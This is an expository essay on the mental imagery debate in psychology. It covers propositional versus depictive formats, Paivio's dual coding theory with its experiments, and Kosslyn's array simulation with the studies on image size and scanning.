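# The mental imagery debate and whether behavior can reveal the format of a representation

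## What a mental image is and what the dispute is about

Mental imagery is experience or processing that resembles perceiving something when that thing is not present to the senses. If you ask someone at the office how many windows their living room has, they will probably report seeing the room and going round it before they answer. Much the same happens when people try to describe the shape of a beagle's ears. Both examples come from *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983) by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of the view that mental images are in some sense picture-like. People also imagine tunes, smells and the feel of a movement, but the dispute has mostly concerned visual imagery.

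What psychologists call the imagery debate began in the early 1970s and concerns what underlies the experience of having a mental image. Both camps accepted that it is some kind of representation, meaning a state of a mind or a machine that carries information about something. One camp held that this representation has a layout like a picture's, and the other held that it is closer to a description. Psychologists soon also asked whether any experiment on behavior could tell the two apart. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the Yale psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued that none could, although he had earlier taken the descriptive side.

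### Experience, content and format

Much of the dispute comes from loose use of the word "image". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates three senses: the experience itself, a picture-like representation that might cause the experience, and a representation of any kind that might cause it. When these senses are confused, someone who doubts the inner picture can seem to doubt the experience.

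Almost nobody in the debate doubts that people experience mental images. Zenon Pylyshyn, the psychologist who did most to attack the picture view, complained that critics kept attributing that doubt to him. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, he accepts that people have these experiences, says there is little disagreement even about what they are like, and asks what produces them.

An image also has content, which is the information it carries. Content includes more than the object the image represents. Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde are the same man, but thinking of him as Jekyll has a different content from thinking of him as Hyde, and leads to different behavior.

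Format is the way a representation encodes its information. A week of temperatures can be recorded as seven numbers or as a line on graph paper, which are different formats with the same content. People rarely confuse content with format for a property like weight, since nobody supposes that an image of an anvil is heavy, but they confuse them much more easily for size and distance. "A large image" may mean an image of something large, or an image that itself takes up a lot of room in some inner medium, and only the second meaning is a claim about format. Pylyshyn also distinguishes format from its physical realization in brain tissue or hardware, because one can describe how a system encodes information without describing what the system is made of.

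Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, states the deflationary position as a "null hypothesis" that thinking with images uses the same format and mechanisms as any other thinking. On this hypothesis, only the subject matter is special, and people who think in images are thinking about how things look, just as an economist thinks about prices. He says that deep down he does not believe the hypothesis, but he holds it because he thinks nobody has yet said clearly what else imagery involves.

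The feeling that a mental image is like a picture is weaker evidence about its format than it appears. Anderson points out that a programmer could write a program that reports picture-like properties while storing only propositions. He calls it a widespread fallacy to assume that data with some property are best explained by a representation with that same property. Pylyshyn draws a parallel with ordinary sight. People looking at a scene have the impression of a detailed panorama, yet when an experimenter alternates two versions of a picture, they can take a long time to spot a large difference in the middle of it. The introspective report may still be right about images, but it could be just as vivid if the underlying format were nothing like a picture.

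### Propositions and arrays

The descriptive camp says that images consist of propositions. Anderson takes his account of propositions from logic and gives them three features. A proposition is abstract, meaning that it does not depend on the sentence that expresses it. It has a truth value, meaning that it is true or false. It also has rules of formation, which determine whether it is well formed. Under an obvious set of rules, ON(CUP, TABLE) is well formed but ON(CUP) is not, because "on" relates two things.

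The first feature is why "propositional" does not mean "verbal". An English speaker and a French speaker use different sentences to say that the cup is on the table, but in most propositional systems both sentences correspond to one entry. (Theorists disagree about whether every paraphrase must share an entry.) A memory can also be verbal without being propositional in Anderson's sense, as when a person stores the phrase "knight attacks king" purely as a string of word sounds. So a theorist who says that images are propositional is not saying that people silently talk themselves through a scene in English.

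But by 1975, in *Representation of Knowledge*, Pylyshyn regretted having used the word, because readers kept taking it to mean "sentence". He preferred "structured descriptions", and he allowed that the descriptions behind visual images might use a special vocabulary, with spatial relations as the paths from one item to the next.

The boundary of the category is not very sharp either. Anderson counts as propositional several of the databases that artificial intelligence researchers had built by then, and he excludes arrays, pictures, procedures and simple lists. He admits that his three features do not provide a mechanical test. For instance, programmers often store propositions as lists, and it could be hard to say exactly when a list has become a proposition. He suggests looking for a clearly identifiable predicate, such as "on", with identifiable arguments, such as the cup and the table.

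The rival format is a picture-like array. Anderson's version is a grid of dots, *m* rows by *n* columns, where each dot has a color and an intensity. The array doesn't have to be a literal picture in the head because, as Kosslyn notes, a computer can store a picture as points in an array without a surface for anyone to look at.

A small case brings out the contrast. Take a star to the left of a plus sign. The proposition LEFT-OF(STAR, PLUS) states the relation outright and leaves the distance open. A grid containing both symbols has to put them some number of columns apart, so it fixes a distance whether or not anyone wanted one. But the grid has no entry for "left of". Some process must work that out by comparing the columns. (Kosslyn's full definition of a depictive representation, in which parts of the representation stand for parts of the object, builds on this kind of layout.)

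Some defenders of imagery, including Kosslyn, his co-author James Pomerantz and the Canadian psychologist Allan Paivio, objected that the picture in the head was a straw man. Anderson disagreed, because Kosslyn and Pomerantz had themselves compared images to displays that a computer generates on a cathode ray tube. Such a display is a spatial array of light information, which is all Anderson means by a picture. He seems to be right, since without the array it is hard to see what definite claim about format remains.

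### The map and the table of distances

An array or a list of propositions produces behavior only when some process reads, searches or changes it. Psychologists therefore speak of a representation-process pair, a representation together with the operations that use it, and they can predict behavior only from the pair. Anderson credits Pylyshyn with this point, though the two drew different conclusions from it. Pylyshyn had already argued that a representation has no structure apart from the processes that build and use it. For example, a star printed beside a plus sign and the written expression (LEFT-OF STAR PLUS) may be the same structure to a process that extracts the same relation from each.

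Kosslyn and Pomerantz illustrated the dispute by comparing two ways to store geographical information: a map with cities marked on it, and a table that lists the distance between every pair of cities. The map stands for an image and the table for a propositional representation. They held that the two contain the same information, since anyone who has one can produce the other. Anderson notes that this is slightly too strong, because a table of distances does not show which way is north. (It also cannot distinguish a layout from its mirror image.) But the two are equivalent for questions about relative position.

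Kosslyn and Pomerantz then argued that the map and the table are good for different tasks. A person would look at the map to see whether three cities lie on a straight line, and add two entries from the table to find the total length of a flight from New York to Los Angeles to Miami. If that is right, someone who answers the straight-line question quickly would seem to have something like a map in the mind.

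Anderson replies that the table can answer the straight-line question. Three cities lie on a line exactly when the two shorter distances add up to the longest. If the distances are 300, 400 and 700 miles, the cities are in line, because 300 + 400 = 700. If the longest were 650 miles instead, the two shorter distances would add up to more than that, so the cities would form a triangle. A device that adds quickly could answer the question from the table sooner than another device could scan a map. Similarly, someone who finds addition hard but has a piece of string marked off in miles may do better with the map on the flight question.

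So how easy a task is depends on both the format and the process that uses it. The map looked better for straight lines because the reader assumed it would be used by a person with good eyesight who disliked arithmetic. Kosslyn and Pomerantz might reasonably reply that psychology studies people like this. But we don't examine mental images with our eyes, as we do paper maps, and a claim about what does operate on mental images needs its own evidence. Anderson thought that efficiency might give a mind reason to have specialized representations for visual material, but he denied that anyone could work out from efficiency what those representations are like.

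### From Wundt to Pylyshyn

Mental images caused little dispute for most of the history of Western thought about the mind. Philosophers gave them a central place in their explanations of thinking, and so did the founders of experimental psychology in the late nineteenth century, Wilhelm Wundt in Germany and William James in the United States. An early reason for doubt came in 1883 from the English scientist Francis Galton, who had asked a large number of people to picture their breakfast table. Pylyshyn recounts in *Mental Imagery* that Galton was surprised by how many said they had no visual images at all.

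The real damage came from a quarrel over whether thought can occur without images. Oswald Külpe, a former student of Wundt's, led a laboratory at Würzburg where two researchers, Mayer and Orth, ran a word-association experiment in 1901. They were also two of its four participants, which was normal practice at the time. Participants heard a word, gave a response and then reported everything that had passed through their minds in between. Mayer, given the word "metre", noticed a conscious event that he could not describe any further, and then said "trochee". After many similar reports, the Würzburg group concluded that some thoughts involve no images. Wundt objected that people were reconstructing their thoughts afterwards and were highly susceptible to suggestion. Edward Titchener, another of Wundt's students, ran similar experiments with observers he had trained, and they reported the faint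 images and bodily sensations that his theory predicted.

Each laboratory's reports matched what its director expected, and no outsider could check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a lasting loss of confidence in introspection to this dispute. Behaviorism, the movement to limit psychology to what an observer can measure, further reduced interest in mental imagery. Its founder, John B. Watson, questioned whether mental images exist at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the decline of interest to around the 1920s and the revival to 1960 onward.

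The revival had partly practical causes. Radar operators, long-distance truck drivers and jet pilots had to stay alert for hours while watching a scene that hardly changed, and laboratory participants in similarly monotonous conditions reported vivid and sometimes bizarre images. These reports were hard to dismiss because they mattered for road and air safety. Later in the decade, Paivio and others showed that imagery improves memory for words, in repeatable experiments that did not depend on introspective reports.

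Meanwhile, psychologists were borrowing heavily from computing, and this led to the dispute. According to Kosslyn, the easiest way to make a computer of that period store information was as descriptions, and many researchers assumed that the mind stores it the same way. Pylyshyn defended this view in his 1973 paper "What the mind's eye tells the mind's brain". He argued that the experience of imagery reveals nothing about how the mind stores information, and that the mind stores all information, including whatever underlies images, as descriptions. His argument reflected an old worry that an inner picture needs an inner viewer, whose own seeing would then need explaining. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had nearly finished a reply by early 1975, but two journals rejected it before a third published it in 1977.

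### Why response time became the main measurement

Both camps needed evidence that did not depend on people's reports of their own mental experience. Whether people answered questions correctly was little help. For example, many people say they have to form an image to work out whether a horse's knees or the tip of its tail is higher off the ground. But a list of facts about horses could give the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which format a person used.

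Response times looked more promising. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) reasoned that if an image is laid out in a spatial medium, its spatial properties should affect how people process it. Attention should take longer to cross a greater distance, and small parts should be harder to find than large ones. A list contains no distances, so there is no obvious reason why looking up a fact about two far-apart places should take longer than looking up a fact about two neighboring ones. An experimenter can measure such differences without asking people what their images are like. From the early 1970s, the leading imagery experiments timed people as they mentally rotated objects or scanned across imagined ones.

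However, the prediction depends on a process in which something moves across the array at a roughly steady speed. A computer program with the same array could go straight to any pair of coordinates, and its response times would not vary with distance. Propositions can also produce a distance effect. If they are linked in a network that joins neighboring places directly and remote ones only through a chain of intermediate places, and the search follows one link at a time, answers about remote places will take longer.

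## Dual coding: separate memory codes for words and pictures

Allan Paivio began his case for imagery with the finding that people remember things better when they can picture them. He explained this by proposing that memory uses two codes, one for language and one for everything else. His dual coding theory also claims that the nonverbal code resembles perception, but most of the evidence for the theory concerns only the number of codes.

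### Two systems and the links between them

Clark and Paivio (1991), in *Dual Coding Theory and Education*, describe the verbal system as a network of word-like codes. These codes are arbitrary, since neither "book" nor the French "livre" looks or sounds like a book. They stay separate when combined, and people generally process them one after another. The nonverbal system contains images, which include the sound of a school bell and the feeling of a clenched jaw as well as visual shapes. Its codes resemble what they stand for, and a single image can carry many parts of a scene at once.

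Referential connections join the two systems, letting a person name a picture or picture something on hearing its name. Associative connections stay within one system, linking "gold" to "metal", or the look of a Bunsen burner to the smell of gas. Whether a word arouses an image depends on the strength of its referential connections, the task, and how readily the person forms images, which varies a lot between people.

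The systems are independent in that each has its own direct input. A drawing of a dog activates the image system directly, whereas the printed word "dog" activates it only through the verbal system. Paivio (1975), in *Perceptual comparisons through the mind's eye*, adds that the image system can operate without any conscious image.

A person can recall an item stored in both systems by retrieving either code. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of retrieving the verbal code for "pencil" and a 30% chance of retrieving the image, and that the two retrievals are independent. Both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the person recalls the item 58% of the time, compared with 40% for the verbal code alone. In general, if the chance of retrieving the verbal code is *v* and the chance of retrieving the image is *i*, the chance of recall is 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *i*). It is higher still if retrieving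 one code helps to retrieve the other.

### Concrete and abstract words

People remember concrete words, such as "pencil", better than abstract words, such as "peace". The theory predicts this because concrete words more often arouse an image. In an experiment in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, participants studied 60 words and recalled about 33% of the concrete ones and 24% of the abstract ones.

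Early experiments tested the alternative explanation that concrete words simply have more verbal associations. Participants saw the first noun of a pair and had to produce the second. *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness* reports Paivio's 1967 finding that a noun's power to evoke images predicted learning even after he controlled for its meaningfulness, a measure of how many associations it brings to mind. When he controlled for imagery instead, the effect of meaningfulness fell to zero. Imagery also mattered more for the first noun, which served as the cue, than for the second.

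The context-availability account is a more serious rival. Psychologists including David Kieras and Paula Schwanenflugel proposed that people understand a word by bringing a suitable context to mind, and that this is easier for concrete words. This would explain the advantage of concrete words without a second code. It would also explain why participants in a 1987 study by Wattenmaker and Shoben recalled concrete sentences better than abstract ones when the sentences came in random order, but not when they formed a coherent paragraph. Dual coding does not obviously predict this, since a concrete sentence should still arouse an image in a paragraph.

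Experimenters have also tried to suppress imagery by showing people flickering visual noise while they study words. In some experiments the concreteness effect disappeared, which favors dual coding. In a later series of four experiments the effect persisted, and the researchers suggested adding context availability to dual coding theory. The effect itself is well established, though its size depends on the words. *Semantic centrality and emotional valence contribute to word memorability* reports experiments with Chinese words in which concreteness did not predict memorability when all the words were highly concrete, but was the strongest predictor when they ranged from moderately to highly concrete. *The differential illusion memory for high-associated abstract concepts (DIM-HA) effect*, from 2024, describes the causes of the concreteness effect as still controversial.

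### Pictures and instructions to form images

People also remember pictures better than words, which psychologists call the picture superiority effect. The review *Visual memory* describes a well-known experiment by Lionel Standing in which participants studied each item for five seconds. Out of 1,000 items of each kind, they remembered 880 photographs of vivid events (such as a dog smoking a pipe), 770 ordinary photographs and 615 words. Paivio's explanation is that people readily name a picture to themselves but do not always picture a word, so they store pictures in both codes more often than words.

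Visual detail does not seem to explain why people remember pictures better than words. According to *Picture superiority not strongly sensitive to image type*, earlier comparisons had shown a trend toward better memory for drawings than for photographs when people could name what was in the photographs.

Anderson doubted that pictures have any special advantage in memory. People can remember words about as well as pictures when they process the words "deeply", attending to what they mean and not just to how they look or sound. Pictures are easy to remember only if people can make sense of them. For example, participants in one experiment remembered snowflakes worse than faces, although snowflakes are visual patterns too.

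Dual coding can accommodate the snowflake results, because a shape without a name gets only one code. It can also accommodate the effect of deep processing, if thinking about a word's meaning tends to arouse an image. But that makes the theory hard to test unless someone can measure whether an image was there. Anderson did not think the snowflake results ruled out picture storage, because pictures might be a poor storage medium without verbal labels to help people find them again.

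The advantage for pictures also depends on how memory is tested. *The Effects of External Cue Overlap and Internal Goals on Selective Memory*, a 2025 study that recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), had participants study items as pictures or as spoken words. When the test cues were line drawings, participants correctly identified 89% of the target items they had studied as pictures and 71% of those they had heard. In a separate experiment with words as cues, the figures were 81% and 78%. A large part of the advantage may therefore come from a match between study and test. Matching probably does not explain all of it, because Gilman and Noyce (2025), in *What role does depth of processing play in the picture superiority effect?*, cite earlier EEG work that distinguished the benefit of matching from the picture advantage itself.

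Telling people to form images also helps them remember. Many memory techniques depend on this, including the method of loci, in which people imagine placing each item along a familiar route. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, offers dual coding as one explanation, since the learner keeps both a vivid image and the item's name. It also cites experiments in which bizarre images improved recall. But the route also provides an ordered set of cues, so the method's success does not by itself show that there is a second code.

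### Two codes need not include a picture

Brain imaging gives some support to separate systems. *Task-invariant networks interfere with and task-specific networks support memory formation*, a meta-analysis of fMRI studies, reports that different brain networks support memory formation for verbal and pictorial material. However, experimenters usually ask for linguistic judgments about words, such as how many syllables they have, and more often ask for perceptual judgments about pictures, such as whether a scene is indoors. The networks could therefore differ because the tasks differed, even if participants stored words and pictures in the same format.

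A more direct test involves people with aphantasia, who report that they cannot form mental images at will. If picture superiority depends on an image code and these people lack one, they should not remember pictures better than words. Yan, Roberts and Bainbridge (2025), in *Challenging dual-coding theory*, report that they do. Dual coding theory could still be right if these people have an image code without experiencing images, which would fit Paivio's early remark that the image system can work unconsciously. But defending the theory this way requires evidence for the code other than the memory advantage that the code is supposed to explain.

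The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* describes dual coding as a natural explanation of why two tasks interfere more when both are visual, but calls the theory's empirical status controversial. Anderson thought psychologists might one day establish that there are two codes, but that this still would not tell them what either code was like.

This is because the formula for two routes includes the chance of retrieving each code but not the code's format. A computer could keep two databases of propositions, one about how words sound and are spelled and one about how objects look. If an entry in one database got lost, the other could still supply the item. The computer might reach the database about appearances more quickly from a drawing than from a word, and abstract words might have no entry there. It would then remember concrete words better than abstract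 ones and pictures better than words, even though it stored no pictures.

### Lamp or zebra

Paivio used size comparisons to study the nonverbal code itself. Earlier, in 1973, Robert Moyer showed people pairs of animal names, such as "frog" and "wolf", and timed how long they took to choose the larger animal. The closer the animals were in size, the longer people took. People show a similar pattern when they compare visible shapes, so Moyer suggested that they turn the names into internal analogs that preserve size, then compare the analogs.

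Paivio first had 49 students rate the size of 176 animals and objects on a nine-point scale. A lamp got 3.18 and a zebra 6.22. Then 20 other people each compared 54 pairs of names, some of which paired an animal with an object. He never showed the same person a name twice, so that they couldn't learn to associate it with the answer "larger". Decisions generally became faster as the ratio between the ratings grew. Errors also fell, from 24% at the smallest ratio (1.17) to none at the largest (7.0).

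Next he compared names with drawings and varied their size on the card. The zebra was drawn larger than the lamp in a matching pair and smaller in a conflicting pair. Participants had to judge by real-life size and ignore the size on the card. Other groups saw similar pairs but judged which object looked farther away, or which name was easier to pronounce.

| Question | Drawings, sizes match | Drawings, sizes conflict | Names, sizes match | Names, sizes conflict |
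|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger in real life? | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Which looks farther away? | 2.30 | 1.41 | not tested | not tested |
| Which name is easier to pronounce? | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

*Average decision times in seconds, from Paivio's 1975 experiments.*

People judged size faster from drawings than from names, and a conflict between printed size and real size slowed them only with drawings. In the distance task, the same conflict in drawings made people faster, because a zebra drawn smaller than a lamp is easy to see as far away. This reversal rules out the explanation that drawings with the wrong relative sizes are just hard to recognize, which would have slowed people in the distance task too. In the pronunciation task, people were faster with names, and size made no difference.

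The experiments had few participants (16 in the first comparison of drawings with names, eight in the distance task), but Paivio repeated both with more people and more pairs and got the same pattern. The results are strong evidence that people don't compare sizes by verbal association alone. Paivio concluded that people used visual analogs in long-term memory.

Anderson replied that a propositional system can store magnitudes too, as arguments of propositions. It might contain SIZE(LAMP, 3.2) and SIZE(ZEBRA, 6.2). An ordinary computer would compare those numbers equally fast whatever the gap, but a different process would not. Suppose each retrieval returns the number with some random error, and the process keeps retrieving both numbers and adding up the differences until the total reaches 12. A gap of three points would take about four rounds, and a gap of one point about twelve. Close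 pairs would also produce more errors, as they did for Paivio. (If the system stored the logarithm of each size, the ratio between sizes would determine the speed.)

Anderson argued that nothing about propositions or images would lead anyone to expect such a process in advance. Psychologists expected the effect because they had already seen it in perception, and the output of perception might itself be propositional.

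A later experiment weakens the link between the size effect and pictures. Paivio and te Linde (1980), in *Symbolic comparisons of objects on color attributes*, asked 87 students to compare objects from memory by brightness or color. Decisions were again faster when the difference was larger, but drawings had no reliable advantage over names, contrary to the prediction. The absence of color in outline drawings doesn't seem to explain this, because in the earlier experiments drawings were faster even when both were the same size on the card and so gave no clue to which object was larger. The distance effect can evidently occur without the picture advantage that Paivio had taken as a sign of the image system.

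Paivio wrote that his data gave no information about the precise form of the analogs, and he did not suppose that the image of an ant takes up less of the brain than the image of an elephant. He also recognized that someone who believed in a single abstract code could explain much of the data by adding an analog process for comparing sizes and assuming that pictures reach the code more easily than words do. He thought such a theory would then work much like his own.

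## The depictive view: Kosslyn's array model of imagery

Kosslyn specified what form the nonverbal code takes, which Paivio had not done, in enough detail to run his account as a computer program. He proposed that a visual image is a depictive pattern in an array, and that the mind constructs this pattern from stored information when it needs one.

### Parts, distances and functional space

For Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979), depiction has two conditions. Each part of the representation stands for a part of the object, and the distances between parts of the representation preserve the relative distances between the corresponding parts of the object. The rear portion of an image of a car, for example, represents the rear of the car. Phrases don't work like this, since "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but doesn't stand for any part of the car.

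A capital T on a grid of five rows and five columns meets both conditions:

```
X X X X X
. . X . .
. . X . .
. . X . .
. . X . .
```

A propositional description of the same letter might consist of three entries:

```
HORIZONTAL(BAR)
VERTICAL(STEM)
MEETS(TOP-OF(STEM), MIDDLE-OF(BAR))
```

In the grid, the top row stands for the bar and the two lowest X's stand for the lower half of the stem. The ends of the bar are four columns apart and the foot of the stem is four rows below the bar, so this T is as tall as it is wide. The description contains elements, such as MEETS, that don't stand for any part of the letter, and it fits a tall, thin T as well as a short, wide one. A theorist could specify the proportions by adding LENGTH(BAR, 4) and LENGTH(STEM, 4), but doesn't have to.

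Any shape shown in the grid has to have a size and an orientation. Kosslyn therefore expected the size of an image to affect how people use it, even when they are answering a question that has nothing to do with size.

The array is a "functional space", which means it only has to be spatial in how processes access its cells. Kosslyn wrote in *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images* (1975) that an image of a triangle need not involve anything triangular in the brain.

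A computer might keep the 25 cells of the T in one long row of memory locations, numbered from the top left. The middle of the bar would then be in location 3, and the top of the stem, directly below it, in location 8. The right end of the bar would be in location 5, beside location 6, which holds the empty cell at the far left of the second row. But the program finds cells by row and column, and moves about by adding or subtracting one. For that program, locations 3 and 8 are neighbors, while 5 and 6 are nearly a full grid apart. (Kosslyn later argued that the brain also has visual areas laid out as literal maps.)

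### How the simulation makes an image of a chair

Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote the program in the 1970s. Their paper, *A Simulation of Visual Imagery* (1977), distinguishes a picture-like "surface representation" from the "deep representation" that generates it, much as a computer generates a display from stored data.

The deep representation has two parts. One is a file of points that records how the object looks, giving each point as a distance and an angle from a center. The program can double the size of an image by doubling every distance, or rotate it by adding the same amount to every angle. The other part is a list of facts in propositional form, including which parts the object has, where they attach, roughly how large they are and how to recognize them. Kosslyn's theory therefore contains many propositions, but it differs from Pylyshyn's in saying that one stage of the process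 is depictive.

The surface representation occupies the visual buffer, a grid that Kosslyn thinks people also use when they see. The buffer has a limited extent, so an image that grows too large spills over the edge. It also has a limited grain, so a small image covers too few cells to show fine detail. Activation is strongest at the center and gradually falls to nothing toward the edge. An image starts to fade as soon as it is formed, and if it is very complex, the first parts can disappear before the program has refreshed the rest.

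Kosslyn and colleagues describe how the program forms a detailed image of a chair:

1. A controlling procedure called IMAGE calls PICTURE, which turns the stored points into a bare outline of a chair in the buffer.
2. IMAGE searches the list of facts and finds that chairs have cushions, which go flush on the seat.
3. PUT, the procedure for adding parts, has to know where the seat is in this particular image, which could be any size and anywhere in the buffer. It calls FIND.
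4. FIND runs a series of tests that together describe a seat. Each test looks for a pattern of points, such as horizontal lines that cross vertical ones. If every test succeeds, FIND returns the seat's coordinates.
5. PUT works out how large the cushion should be, and PICTURE draws it.

If the chair is too small for FIND to locate the seat, the program leaves out the cushion.

To answer a question about the image, such as whether the chair has arms, the program uses a procedure called LOOKFOR, which looks up the relative size of the arms and calculates how densely packed the points should be for FIND to detect the arms. If the image is too small, ZOOM moves its points outward, and the program can fill in parts it had to omit before. If the image is too large, PAN pulls the points inward. SCAN moves the points across the buffer to bring another part of the chair to the center, where the image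 is sharpest, and ROTATE turns them around a pivot. If FIND still can't locate any arms, the program answers no.

The simulation deals fairly well with the old worry that an inner picture needs an inner viewer. Its "mind's eye" is FIND and its tests, and a test for crossing lines doesn't need an image of its own. The program also accommodates an objection that goes back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. An image of John sitting could represent John, only his head, or bent knees in general, and nothing in the image determines which. Kosslyn and colleagues agree, and conclude that images can't be the only kind of representation in memory. In their program, facts in long-term memory determine what an image represents.

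### Building an image from units

The model predicts that an image with more parts will take longer to form, because PUT adds them one at a time. Kosslyn's group tested this by showing people drawings of animals, either on a single page or with the parts spread over two or five pages, and asking them to "glue" the parts together mentally. People later took longer to form images of animals they had studied on more pages. Once they had formed an image, the number of pages did not affect how quickly they found its parts.

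In another experiment, two groups saw the same geometric figures with different descriptions. One group might read that a figure was "two overlapping rectangles", and the other that it was a central square with four squares attached. The time to form the image increased linearly with the number of units in the description.

These results are good evidence that people assemble images from stored units, but weaker evidence that the assembled image is depictive. Someone who thinks an image is just a structured description would also expect a five-unit description to take longer to assemble than a two-unit one.

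Image size provides a more specific test of the model. People took longer to form images in which an animal seemed large than images in which it seemed small. According to the model, this is because a large image leaves room for more details. If so, the difference should disappear for drawings whose parts are easy to see at either size. Kosslyn's group found that it did for simple line drawings.

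### Looking for a rabbit's ears

The best-known experiments measured how long people took to find something in an image they had already formed. Kosslyn asked participants to imagine a rabbit next to an elephant or a fly, with both animals in proportion, so the rabbit had to be small beside the elephant but could be large beside the fly. Participants were then given the name of a possible part, such as "ears", looked for it on the imagined rabbit, and pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the rabbit had it. They took longer when the rabbit was next to the elephant.

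Kosslyn tested the possibility that elephants are simply more distracting than flies by having people imagine animals beside huge flies or tiny elephants. The result reversed, and people were slower to find an animal's parts when it was beside a huge fly. In all, he reported six experiments in which people found parts more slowly on smaller images, including some in which participants set the size of a single animal directly. Participants often said they had to "zoom in" on a small image before they could see the part.

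Adding material to the image also slowed people down. They took longer to find an animal's parts when they imagined it beside a 16-cell grid painted on the wall than beside a four-cell grid, and longer when they imagined it beside four digits than beside two. Size and number of parts independently affected how long people took.

Anderson set out a fairly simple propositional explanation. Someone who imagines a rabbit at a small size might activate fewer propositions about it. The proposition about its ears would then be less likely to be active when the person was asked about them, and retrieving it would take time. Kosslyn and Pomerantz called this ad hoc, since nothing about propositions explains why an instruction to imagine something small should make people retrieve less information. Anderson replied that the grain limit was no less ad hoc, because small images could just as well have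 had a finer grain. He also doubted whether Kosslyn had shown that real objects become harder to inspect over the range of sizes in his experiments.

Anderson had a stronger point about the effect of extra digits. Imagery theorists often claimed that people could process an entire image at once, however complex it was, so they had no obvious reason to expect extra digits to slow anyone down. Anderson's own propositional model, ACT, already limited how many propositions could be active at once, for unrelated reasons.

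The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that separated the size of a part from how strongly people associate it with the animal. A cat's claws are smaller than its head, but people associate claws with cats more strongly. If people check a list of properties with the strongest associations at the top, they should confirm "claws" faster than "head". People who answered without instructions to use imagery did confirm the smaller, more strongly associated parts faster. When people looked for the parts on a mental image, they confirmed the larger ones faster.

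A buffer with a fixed grain produces this result without further assumptions. Suppose an imagined cat is 40 cells long, with a head that takes up eight cells and a claw that takes up one. If the cat shrinks to ten cells, the head still has two cells, but the claw would need a quarter of a cell. The program would have to zoom in to find the claw, but could find the head more easily.

The experiment rules out a list that people always search in order of association, but not propositions altogether, because a propositional system could follow a rule that activates a part only if that part would look larger than some minimum size. That rule would explain the results for both the rabbit and the cat. But a theorist would probably have thought of it only after seeing how the buffer behaves, which seems a modest point in Kosslyn's favor.

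Kosslyn also used memory experiments to test whether the array has a function in thinking. An image might be like the lights on an old computer, which flicker in step with a calculation but play no part in it. In these experiments, people imagined pairs of objects, either at their normal relative sizes or with the second object tiny. They later remembered the second object much less well if they had imagined it tiny. This happened even when they had been told how the objects should interact, so the difference was not due to people imagining different relations in the two conditions. The result makes it harder to argue that size is part of the experience but has no effect on mental processing. However, people might also forget the tiny object if they activated fewer propositions about it.

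### Zooming in and changing size

The simulation changes an image's size in small steps so it can check after each one whether the image is large enough. It could also let the image fade and generate a new one at the right size, which Kosslyn and colleagues call a "blink" transformation. Early results suggested that people generally took longer to replace an image this way than to change its size gradually.

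Experiments by several groups had found that people take longer to imagine larger changes of size. Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Varieties of Size-Specific Visual Selection*, found a similar effect with real stimuli: people responded more slowly the further a stimulus was from the size they expected. They identified a fast way of adjusting for size that did not depend on the shape, and a slow one that resembled the size changes in imagery experiments. People used the slow one when they had to pick out a particular shape from something superimposed on it. This supports the idea that imagery and perception share a process for changing size, but that process could still operate on a description that has a size entry.

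Size also affects how long an image lingers. In a preliminary experiment, people imagined four digits as large or as small as possible, and then sometimes had to put them aside and check a property of an animal. This check took longer after large digits. Kosslyn proposed that the old image had to fade before a new one could use the same space. He warned that he still needed a control condition in which people answered without imagery.

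### When an imagined elephant no longer fits

If the buffer has a limited extent, images should have a maximum size. To look for this limit, Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to imagine an object far away and then imagine walking toward it. All of them said the object seemed to loom larger. They stopped when the image seemed to "overflow", so that they could no longer see the whole object at once, and estimated how far away the object was. Some gave the distance in words, and others moved a tripod to the same distance from a blank wall.

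An object of length *L* at an estimated distance *d* takes up a visual angle of 2 arctan(*L*/2*d*). If the largest angle an image can fill is the same for every object, the overflow distance should be proportional to the object's length. If that limit were 20 degrees, a mouse 10 centimeters long would overflow at about 28 centimeters, and an elephant 3 meters long at about 8.5 meters.

Across five experiments, the correlation between object length and estimated distance ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. When people imagined pictures they had been shown, the angle stayed roughly constant across object sizes. When they imagined animals from their names alone, the angle was sometimes smaller for larger animals, which a fixed limit doesn't predict.

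The correlation is weaker evidence for a visual buffer than it looks, because anyone who knows that you have to stand farther back to take in an elephant than a mouse could produce it without one. The agreement between different measures of the angle is more interesting. Kosslyn's group got similar estimates by asking people to show the size of an image with their hands, and by timing how long they took to scan the longest line they could imagine without overflow. The timing measure relies on the finding in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978) that scanning farther across an image takes longer.

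Even if the limit is real, it may not be the edge of an array. Kosslyn acknowledged that it could instead be a limit on how much the "mind's eye" can process at once, and that he could not yet tell which. The overflow experiments therefore tested the buffer and the processes that inspect it together.

### How much the array explains

The psychologist John Antrobus objected, in a commentary published with the 1979 paper, that the simulation's grid was itself propositional. He argued that the program describes each dot by stating its *x* and *y* coordinates, and that any statement of a relation is a proposition. Kosslyn and colleagues had addressed this kind of argument in the paper. They said that many simpler operations might define the array, just as a programming language builds an array from simpler instructions, but that the explanation belongs at the level where the array has spatial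 properties. This seems right, because Antrobus's reasoning would also imply that a digital photograph is not a picture.

Antrobus also said that the experiments did not compare the array with a worked-out alternative. He thought that showing the array matters would require evidence that forming an image lets a program extract information it could not get from long-term memory alone. That is a harder test than showing that images have sizes, and the experiments on size do not meet it.

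The philosopher Kim Sterelny made a related criticism in *The Imagery Debate* (1986), arguing that Kosslyn had made the picture view intelligible by sacrificing its explanatory power. He thought the idea of depictive representation in the brain was intelligible in principle, but that Kosslyn had not given a satisfactory account of depiction.

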